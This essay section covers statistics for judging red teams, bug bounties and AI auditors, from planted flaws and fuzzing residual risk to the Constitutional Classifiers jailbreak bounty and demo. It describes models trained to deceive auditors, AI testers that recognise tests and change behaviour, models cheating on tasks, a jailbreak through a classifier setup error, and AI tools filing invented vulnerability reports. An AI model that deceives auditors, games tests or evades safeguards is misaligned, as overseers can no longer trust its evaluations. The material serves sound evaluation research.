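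Zhang and colleagues report that adding a system or task to their benchmark takes up to tens of hours. At 20 hours each, 39 flaws would take one person about five months. Detecting a doubled rate from natural findings could take 23 paid engagements per team, which would cost more. The company can also reuse the planted flaws on other testers for as long as the flaws stay secret. It should spread them over several targets, because a system with 39 severe flaws would look odd, and the testers might spend all their time writing up planted flaws instead of looking for natural ones.

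### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Everything above assumes that planted flaws are of the same kind as natural ones and equally hard to find. If natural flaws are only half as likely to be found, the true number is twice the estimate. South's one natural severe finding would then imply four severe flaws in the company's systems instead of two. Comparing the testers' skill is safer because the error may affect both equally, but the comparison is wrong if the planted flaws suit one tester's methods better.

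AuditBench is the best test of how much the method of planting flaws matters. It has four groups of models with the same 14 behaviours, and the groups differ only in how the researchers trained them. Averaged across the tools, the AI auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest. If an auditor had found ten problems that nobody planted, the 51.3% rate would imply about 19 in total and the 22.2% rate about 45, and a judge would have no way of knowing which rate to use.

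The training method also affected which tools looked best. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and the best tool found the behaviour 86.6% of the time. The hardest had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. On those models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than about two points. A company that tested auditors only on the easiest models could well hire the wrong one.

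Researchers aren't sure whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be too easy to catch, because narrow training leaves traces that a behaviour acquired gradually might not. Taylor and colleagues trained their models specifically to deceive auditors, which may have made them harder to catch than models that go wrong by accident. They add that models that reason about their own deception could be easier or harder to catch.

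Some evidence suggests that skill at finding planted flaws carries over to natural ones. Anthropic's AI red-teamer found seven of ten planted behaviours, and it also found natural ones in Claude Opus 4 that the company described when it released the model. So the tool can find natural problems, but we can't tell whether it finds 70% of them, because nobody knows how many there were.

A judge can't remove this bias but can find out how much it matters. Different people should plant flaws independently, some obvious and some deliberately obscure, and the judge should report the find rate for each group of flaws. If South beats North in every group, the choice of flaws probably didn't decide the result. If the ranking changes from group to group, the judge should not name a winner.

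### Real past flaws and the problem of memory

To avoid artificial flaws, a judge can reuse real ones. The judge gives the tester an old version of a program, from before a severe flaw was repaired, and checks whether the tester finds the flaw. But this test can only use flaws that somebody has already found. It leaves out flaws that every tester has missed, so the find rate is probably higher than it would be for flaws in general.

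Results also depend on which past flaws are used. Besides EVMbench, which draws mostly on audit contests, Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 flaws that attackers had exploited after mid-February 2026. The best agent found 65% of these, while the best on EVMbench found 47.5%. One reason may be that attackers often use well-known kinds of flaw, since all or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22. An agent that came second on EVMbench came last on the exploited flaws, with 30%. Chance may explain some of these differences, because with only 22 flaws, a score of 65% is consistent with a true rate from 44% to 81%.

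Peng and colleagues chose recent flaws because an AI tester may have read about older ones in training. About 36 of the 40 projects in EVMbench date from before August 2025, and OpenZeppelin notes that one leading model's training data ran until that month. The newer flaws may have been easier, so the higher score on them doesn't rule out an effect of memory. BountyBench offers more direct evidence about its own agents. Of the $9,700 worth of flaws they found, $7,920 worth were published after the model's training data ended, so memory can explain at most 18% of the total.

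Newer models may differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from September 2026 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen the flaws before, so it built a second version of the test from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
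| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Memory could account for the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder. A judge could test this by running an older model whose training ended before either set became public. If that model also does much worse on the new flaws, they are harder. Either way, the new set shows the difference between Astra and Sol more clearly. Astra scores about seven times as high as Sol on the new set but only about 1.3 times as high on the old one, partly because scores can't exceed 100%.

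Private flaws avoid the problem for longer. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models by how many of 100 unpublished web systems they can attack through all four required stages. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22, followed by two models with 21, and the fifth-place model had 12. Even the gap between first and fifth is not conclusive, because luck would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time if the two models had faced separate sets of 100. BB Arena also markets systems for training AI, so the reliability of its ranking depends on how well it keeps those systems separate from the ones it uses for testing.

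Recent flaws soon become less useful for testing AI models, because newer models may have been trained on reports of them. The incidents that Peng and colleagues used were new to every model in their test, but they have been public since early 2026. A judge can check for this by giving an AI tester the repaired version of the program. If the tester still reports the old flaw, it is probably recalling it from training.

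An AI tester may also recognise that it is taking a test, even if it has never seen the flaws. It might then search harder than it would on an ordinary job, or stop once it finds a flaw that looks planted. OpenAI observed that agents in EVMbench sometimes stopped after one flaw instead of auditing the whole program, so planting several flaws in a target tests thoroughness better than planting one.

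Realistic materials make a test harder to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied the reverse case, in which the model is the target and an AI auditor invents situations for it. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the rate at which its conversations could pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, which suggests that the artificial settings had not distorted that behaviour much. Nobody has shown that artificial settings have as little effect on AI testers, so a company should plant the flaws in its own code and assign the work as it would any other job.

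## What it means when testers find nothing severe

If North and South test separate copies of the company's new payment agent and neither team reports a severe flaw, the agent may have none. But each team may have missed a flaw because it was poor at finding severe ones, stopped too early, or worked under a contract that barred it from testing the part with the flaw.

North found 2 of the 20 severe flaws that the company planted in its copy of the earlier systems, and South found 10 of 20. If natural flaws are about as hard to find, these rates of 10% and 50% show how much each team's silence is worth. Let c be the chance, before testing, that the agent has one severe flaw, and d the chance that a search would find it. After an empty report, the chance that the flaw exists is

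c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]

If c is 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the search would find the flaw | Chance that the flaw exists after an empty report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% (North) | 47% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% (South) | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

North's empty report is very weak evidence that there are no severe flaws. Even if the teams' misses are independent, the two reports together only lower the chance of a severe flaw to 31%, barely less than with South's report alone.

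A narrow scope lowers the find rate in the same way. If the flaw is equally likely to be in the agent or in its connection to the bank, and the contract excludes the connection, South's 50% becomes 25%. *Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, explains that fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of generated inputs, can't find bugs in code they can't reach. A good score on planted flaws won't reveal the problem if the company planted them all within the scope. The judge has to list the components and harms that worry the owner, then check in the logs which of them the tester examined.

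The timing of findings can help show whether a tester stopped too early. If a team found eight medium flaws in its first week, three in its second and none in its third, more time would probably have added little. If it was still finding eight a week when the contract ended, it may have found nothing severe only because the money ran out. Effort figures also need checking, because some people who sign up for a test barely try. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes tests of an AI model's safeguards, counts queries only from users whose queries the safeguards refused more than 5% of the time. The other users may have wanted free access to the model.

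Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Those questions cover skill and effort, but anyone judging a red team, bug bounty or model audit also has to ask what the testers did not examine.

### What a clean record rules out

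If each attempt has a chance p of exposing a severe flaw, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is close to

p = 3/n

The rule of three estimates an upper limit on the rate of severe findings by dividing 3 by the number of independent attempts that found none. After 300 such attempts, the rate is probably below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the formula to surgeons who have performed a procedure more than 30 times without a disaster.

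A failure rate below 1% can still cause a great deal of harm. If users make a million similar requests, a 1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures. Testers would need three million attempts without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million.

The limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tester tried ten small variations on each of 30 ideas, and variations on one idea tend to fail together, the 300 attempts count as closer to 30, and the limit is about 10%. Even with 300 independent attempts, the limit rises from 1% to 1.3% if the grader misses a quarter of real successes.

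The limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, though people often use it as one because it seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one system has no failures in 300 attempts and another has two in 1,000. Treating the 1% limit as an estimate makes the first system look five times as dangerous as the second, which has a measured rate of 0.2%, so the company would spend its repair budget on the wrong system. If similar systems fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and the company counts that experience as 1,000 extra attempts with one failure, the estimates become 1/1,300 (0.08%) for the first system and 3/2,000 (0.15%) for the second.

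### Whether new flaws are still turning up

Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species they haven't caught yet. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is the number of species caught exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of insects caught, n. Likewise, if 120 reports include 18 flaws that testers reported only once, the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 18/120, or 15%.

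This is because, if the 120 reports were shuffled, the last one would describe a new flaw only if no other report described the same flaw. That is true of 18 of the 120 reports, or 15%. This estimate is rough. If testers reported ten other flaws exactly twice each, the 95% range is about 5% to 25%.

The calculation uses duplicate reports, which triage normally merges, so the judge should record how many times testers reported each flaw. If a bounty doesn't pay for duplicates, a flaw that several people found may look as if only one person found it, which makes the estimate too high.

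The estimate for severe flaws can be much higher than the overall 15%. If only three of the 120 reports describe severe flaws, and each describes a different one, then f₁ and n are both 3 and the estimate is 100%. There is no sign that testers are running out of severe flaws to find, even though most reports now repeat known flaws. But three reports are too few to prove that more severe flaws exist. If there were only three, all equally easy to find, three reports would still cover all of them 22% of the time.

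When two testers search the same target independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The planted-flaw calculation works here too, with the first tester's 20 findings in place of the planted flaws:

N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25, which leaves about five. Luck alone would allow a total of up to about 36.

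Differences in how hard flaws are to find can cause a much larger error. Suppose the target has 60 flaws, 20 easy and 40 hard. The first tester finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the second finds 60% and 7.5%. On average they will report 20 and 15 flaws with about 10 in common, as before, but they will have missed 35 flaws instead of five. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy flaws, so it gives little information about the hard ones. The estimated total will also be too small if testers share notes or use the same AI model, because they overlap more, and too large if they divide the work between them, because they overlap less.

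The PHP audits show how misleading agreement between teams can be. If the four teams found no critical flaws beyond the two they shared, the overlap formula gives a total of two. But in November the project patched seven, and at least six of those were new.

### Residual risk in automated testing

When testers have reported nothing severe, both formulas end in zero divided by zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this for fuzzers by counting the different paths that inputs follow through the program's code, which are more common than bugs. An input that triggers an undiscovered crash counts as following a new path. The chance that the next input finds a new crash is therefore at most the chance that it finds a new path, which Good-Turing can estimate even when there have been no crashes.

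Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths through the code that only one input had followed. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gave an estimated chance of about seven in a million that the next input would follow a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 such paths remained and the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million, or about one new path every 15 minutes. The fuzzer found no crashes all week, and the falling estimate made that result more informative each day.

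A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer has yet to find, using f₂, the number it has followed exactly twice:

missing paths = f₁² / (2f₂)

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had followed 447 paths once and 70 twice, which gave an estimate of about 1,430 paths left to find. It found only 448 more in the rest of the week, and the final estimate was that 16 remained. The early estimate was therefore about three times too high.

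Good-Turing also overstates the risk when discoveries come in bunches. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a fuzzer's hundredth run enters a new region of the program and touches about a thousand new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate is that number divided by the 100 runs, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 3%.

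On eight real programs, this correction cut the typical error to about a fifth, but it worked less well as a measure of danger. On four programs with real bugs, the old estimate was roughly 120 to 3,600 times the true chance of finding a bug, and the corrected estimate was still 40 to 350 times the true chance. Most new code contains no bug, so an estimate based on new code is a safe upper limit but a poor guide to how many bugs remain.

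Estimates of the remaining risk can also be too low. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

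Human red teamers and AI agents also learn from their attempts, so the same warning probably applies to them. A judge can still use Böhme's idea by counting distinct kinds of partial success, such as getting a payment agent to open an account but not to pay. Testers who keep finding new kinds have not exhausted the ways into the system, even if they have found nothing severe. If they stop finding new kinds, that is some reassurance, but only about the approaches they were using.

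### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats every failed attempt alike, but some come closer to succeeding than others. An AI model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the chance of a dangerous answer to each test prompt, then uses the largest values to forecast how the model will behave when it receives far more prompts.

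Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is roughly the chance for the worst of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the threshold models that insurers use, suggests that under fairly general conditions

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

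Suppose a company tests 1,000 prompts. The worst gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the tenth worst once in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth worst represents one prompt in 100 and the worst represents one in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts become ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third twice more, to about 2.7 and then 1.8, the worst of 100,000 prompts should get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. Yet a test that took one answer from each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

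The forecast is sensitive to those few prompts. If the worst prompt had succeeded once in 32,000 tries instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about once in 340.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast based on a log-normal distribution. But the average error, on a log scale, was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that weren't within a factor of ten were often far off.

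Most of these results concern the chance that a model will produce a specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as were tested, while popular models answer billions of requests a day.

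When harmful answers are rare, estimating how often they occur by sampling whole answers takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce it with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version.

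Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original is then 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would include no harmful answer 95% of the time. Testers could then conclude from the rule of three only that the chance is probably below 0.6%.

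Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The results generally agreed, though their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The ordinary samples also showed that a model that answers a request safely once may still give a harmful answer another time. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, without any jailbreak. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

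They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another AI model reword each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting the risk from another.

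Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. This may have been an easy test, because a random split can put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The method needs the model's weights, which outside testers of closed models seldom have. It also relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and it could miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. The tests covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

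### When an attacker searches deliberately

All these forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers choose their prompts. For the Phi-4 request, someone who picked the most effective of the 25 rewordings would raise the chance of a harmful answer about 200,000-fold. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, and they name this as a subject for further work.

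Suppose one prompt in ten million would defeat a model's safeguards. A tester who tries a million random prompts has only about a 10% chance of finding one. An attacker who could use the model's responses to rule out half the remaining prompts at each step would need only 24 steps. Real feedback is never that clear, but even weak feedback can make an adaptive search far faster than a random one.

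Any estimate of residual risk should state which attackers it covers. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good-Turing estimate to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient than the tester's. A red team could similarly report "no severe finding in 300 hours by three experts without access to the weights". The owner can then judge whether likely attackers have more time, skill or access.

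### A bounty that found nothing, and a demo that did

In 2025 Anthropic reported on two large searches for a universal jailbreak in models protected by Constitutional Classifiers. These AI filters check what users write and what the model answers, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules. The private search was a bounty for jailbreaks that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe choosing 405 people from 800 applicants and offering them up to $15,000 for one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The public search was a week-long demo with eight questions about chemical weapons.

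| | Private bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | two months | seven days |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The bounty produced no success in about 4,720 hours, so by the rule of three, the success rate was probably below one per 1,570 hours. Someone who heard only about the bounty might have concluded that the classifiers couldn't be beaten, but the result doesn't support that stronger claim. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. At the low end, the limit is one success per 1,080 hours.

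The demo's result, one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, is within both limits. If that was the true rate for both systems, the private bounty had a 28% chance of finding nothing (e^(−4,720/3,700)), so the two results are compatible even if the systems were equally strong. They probably weren't, because the private version was so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, and Anthropic had since worked to reduce such refusals. The demo's automatic grader also gave participants quick feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have.

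Participants in the bounty had some partial successes, even though the final count was zero. Of the 113 reports they submitted, nine got answers to more than six of the ten questions, where an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from a model without safeguards. Under a stricter rule that required similar detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions. The grading inflated some of the higher scores by giving points to long answers that weren't very useful. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest, so a different set of questions could have changed the results.

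One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in their system setup, which let the model send up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but an attacker could exploit either kind of failure, so an owner asking whether the whole system was safe should have counted it as a severe finding.

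The bounty also lacked a direct measure of the testers' skill. Anthropic chose people partly for their red-teaming experience, but Sharma and colleagues don't report giving them a version with a known weakness. If most of them had found such a weakness, their failure on the real system would have been much stronger evidence that it was sound.

The demo shows how much a result can depend on when the test stops. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that only one of the four had a clearly universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. If success had been equally likely on each day, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. The participants had probably learned from earlier attempts, as adaptive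 fuzzers do, so a constant hourly success rate is a poor model. Anthropic also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to keep trying.

By the end of the demo, testers had found one clearly universal jailbreak, and they had found it only once. By Good-Turing logic, a single discovery gives no reason to think it was the only such jailbreak. Developers have since strengthened their safeguards, so neither result is good evidence about current systems.

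## Paying and ranking testers without rewarding volume

Pay affects how long testers search, as it may have done in Anthropic's demo. It also affects which flaws they look for and report, and how severe they claim those flaws are. When testers work under different pay schemes, differences in their results may therefore come from the schemes rather than the testers.

### How testers game each rule

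A bounty that pays $500 for every confirmed finding makes it more profitable to look for minor flaws than severe ones. If 40 hours of work would yield ten minor flaws or give a one in five chance of finding a severe one, a tester can expect $5,000 from looking for minor flaws and $100 from looking for a severe one. The bounty for a severe flaw would have to be $25,000 for the two to pay equally.

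Testers paid per report can earn more by splitting one flaw into several reports. If six pages of a website lack the same permission check, one report covering them all earns $500, while six separate reports earn $3,000. Reviewers who merge reports with the same cause will stop the overpayment, but the tester loses only the time it took to write five extra reports.

Even worthless reports can pay. If an AI tool writes a report in five minutes and reviewers wrongly award a $500 bounty to one in 100, the submitter earns an average of $5 per report, or $60 an hour. Reviewers spend much more time on each report than the submitter does. At the curl project, each report occupied three or four people for about half an hour or more, so a hundred would take about 150 person-hours or more.

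Paying by severity reduces these problems, but less than one might expect. In July, GitHub (2026) published separate rates for the public and for an invite-only "VIP" programme. Here is what North and South would have earned for their original findings.

| Rule | Low | Medium | High | Critical | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
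| GitHub, public | $250 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $35,500 | $15,250 |
| GitHub, VIP | $1,000 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $137,500 | $50,000 |

North earns more than twice as much as South at either of GitHub's rates, even though South's findings were worth almost ten times as much under the invented loss estimates used earlier. A tester can still do well by reporting many minor flaws unless rewards rise very steeply with severity.

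Severity rates also tempt testers to overrate. Suppose a tester claims that a medium finding is high, and the reviewer accepts the claim 30% of the time and otherwise pays the medium rate. At GitHub's public rates the claim is worth $2,900 on average (0.3 × $5,000 + 0.7 × $2,000), while an honest rating earns $2,000. To remove the temptation, a fine for overrating would have to exceed

q × (H − M) / (1 − q)

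where q is the chance that a false claim succeeds, and H and M are the rates for high and medium findings. Here the fine would have to be about $1,290. That would also punish honest mistakes, which are common, since many of Wunder and colleagues' raters disagreed with their own earlier ratings. It is safer to pay according to the rating of a reviewer who hasn't seen the tester's.

Money isn't the only reason testers overrate flaws. After curl had gone more than eight months without paying bounties, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that researchers practically never understate a problem. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports for no payment. The curl team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, so the exaggeration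 was mostly in reporting ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities.

A single top prize has the opposite fault to a flat rate, because it can pay too little for a tester's time. A tester with a 1% chance of winning $50,000 for 100 hours of work can expect $500, or $5 an hour. Ordinary work at $60 an hour would pay $6,000 for the same time, so the prize pays better only for someone with more than a 12% chance of winning. In Anthropic's private bounty for a universal jailbreak, participants spent about 4,720 hours in total. If one of them had won the full $15,000, the group would have averaged about $3 an hour.

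Testers who stay have a reason to gamble on finding a critical flaw. One method might reliably find three high-severity flaws, while another has a 3% chance of finding a critical one. If only critical flaws earn the $50,000, the reliable method pays nothing and the gamble pays $1,500 on average. The earlier estimates valued a high-severity flaw at $18,000 and a critical one at $270,000, so the company would have gained $54,000 from the reliable method and $8,100 on average from the gamble. A tester with a nearly universal jailbreak also has a reason to delay reporting it while improving it, which leaves the flaw unfixed for longer.

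### What happened when Google raised its top rewards

Google kept the rewards in its main bug bounty almost unchanged from 2013 until July 2024, when it raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for its least important products stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) used Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They excluded duplicates, ordinary bugs and anything from special grants or events, which left 957 security bugs from 487 researchers.

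| | Bugs per month before | Bugs per month after | Elasticity (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | about 37 | about 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In the most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

Elasticity here is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward Google actually paid. In the most sensitive systems, which Google calls Tier 0, the number of bugs rose by 900% and the average reward by 124%, for an elasticity of about 7.2. For all bugs, the elasticity was about 0.2, so doubling the average reward would bring in only about 20% more bugs.

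The higher rewards look like a great success when bugs are sorted by tier, but only a modest one when they are sorted by severity. A bug's tier depends only on its target, so a weak attack on a Tier 0 system still counts as Tier 0, while an attack that takes over a minor product may be critical in severity. The number of high and critical bugs rose, but so did the number of other bugs. The share that were high or critical went from about 28% to 33%, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

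Google raised its maximum rewards most for systems in the top tier, Tier 0, so testers seeking higher rewards would have moved to those systems without necessarily finding more severe attacks there. The payments fit this explanation, since Tier 0 bugs found after the change earned $16,626 on average and at most three can have earned the full $101,010. A company that wants testers to find more severe attacks, rather than give particular systems more attention, may have to raise rewards for severe attacks specifically.

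The tenfold increase comes from only 26 bugs, six in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six. If the rate had stayed the same, each bug would have had a one in four chance of falling in the last six months, and the chance of 20 or more falling there would have been less than one in a million, so luck is a poor explanation. But by the same calculation, the true rate could have grown anywhere from fourfold to thirtyfold. If three of the later bugs had arrived before July, the elasticity would have been about 3.8 instead of 7.24.

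Other changes could have contributed to the rise. Google's old reward table had no Tier 0 column, so if reviewers applied the label more readily once the new table appeared, part of the rise is relabelling. Google also launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud bugs, the increase in total bugs disappeared, but Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports still rose significantly. They also didn't know how many bugs there were to find, and new features may have added some.

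Two Google bounties whose reward tables had not changed served as a comparison. The number of bugs there rose from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, so there was no sign of a general surge, yet their average payment rose by 76%. Average pay evidently depends on which bugs happen to arrive as well as on the published rates, which is another reason not to take the elasticities too literally.

The extra bugs in sensitive systems came from both experienced researchers and newcomers. People who had reported to Google before found fewer bugs overall after the change, but more in Tier 0 and more that were marked as exceptional quality, so they seem to have redirected their effort. The number of newcomers hardly grew, but a few were unusually productive, and the pattern did not depend on any one person. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants report bugs they come across in other work and care little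 about the reward, while professionals choose targets partly by how much they can earn.

The extra Tier 0 bugs were fairly cheap. At the old rate, Google would have paid about $15,000 for two Tier 0 bugs in six months. It paid about $333,000 for 20, which is roughly $18,000 for each of the 18 additional bugs if the new rewards caused the whole increase. Higher payments for other bugs would add to that cost. We can't tell how many of these bugs Google's own engineers would have found in time, and the study ends before AI tools became common in bug hunting.

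### Why hunters leave old programmes

Some of Google's productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case those companies lost what Google gained. Older evidence suggests that hunters do move this way. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016). Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch, then fell roughly in proportion to t^(−0.4), where t is the number of weeks since launch. At that rate, a programme would get about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many after a year.

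For an individual hunter, rewards in one programme add up faster than the number of bugs, because later bugs tend to pay more. But few hunters get that far. Total rewards after k bugs grew as k^1.40, while the chance of reaching the kth bug fell as k^(−1.85). Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get the expected payoff:

k^1.40 × k^(−1.85) = k^(−0.45)

By the tenth bug, this payoff is about 35% of what it was for the first. Across all programmes, it grows as k^1.24 × k^(−1.05), or k^0.19, so it is about 1.5 times as high at the tenth bug as at the first. Moving between programmes therefore pays better than staying in one. These figures leave out the cost of the hunters' time, which Maillart and colleagues could not measure.

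New launches also drew reports away from existing programmes. In simple versions of Maillart and colleagues' model, each new programme in a month was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports at every existing one. The data suggested that older programmes lost fewer reports, although the researchers had expected the oldest to lose the most. This is possibly because hunters who chase fresh targets had already left the old programmes.

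A fall in reports to an old bounty is weak evidence that the target has become safer. The company should check how many hunters are still looking, and might offer a temporary bonus after a major update to bring some back. Comparisons between hunters should also account for programme age, because someone who joins every bounty in its first week will report more per hour than an equally skilled hunter who stays with an old one.

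### How bounties changed in 2026

Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports used to be real, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted more AI-written reports of invented flaws. Even at one and a half person-hours per report, the low end of Stenberg's estimate, the time spent reviewing reports for each real vulnerability rose from about 10 hours to more than 30. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

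Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the junk had almost gone and 15% to 16% of reports were real again. Better AI tools are probably a large part of the explanation. The number of reports had also doubled, which removing a reward should not cause, and people from many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that money had caused the problem. Money alone doesn't explain the earlier flood either, since reports to comparable paid bounties, such as Ruby's and Node's, had stayed flat or declined.

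Accurate reports proved harder to manage than fabricated ones. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that every report in recent months had involved AI and that most were correct, though far too long. About ten arrived each day. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and to report only high and critical ones privately. The change gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws, but it reserves the private channel for the few reports that most need it. More than 90% of past submissions proved to be below high severity.

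GitHub kept its bounty but made it harder to earn money from weak reports. It had already begun to require a working demonstration of each attack and to send merchandise instead of money for findings with little effect on security. In July it limited people without a track record to four initial reports and cut its public rates. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that the public reward for a critical finding is now $10,000, whereas it used to be $20,000 to more than $30,000. Testers in the VIP programme still get $30,000 or more.

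GitHub says that testers will now earn more by submitting better reports, not more of them, but testers can still qualify for its higher-paying VIP programme through volume. One critical finding is enough, as are two high, four medium or seven low ones. The first seven low findings earn $250 each at the public rate, or $1,750 in total, and each one after that earns $1,000. A tester who is good only at finding minor flaws could therefore earn quite a lot.

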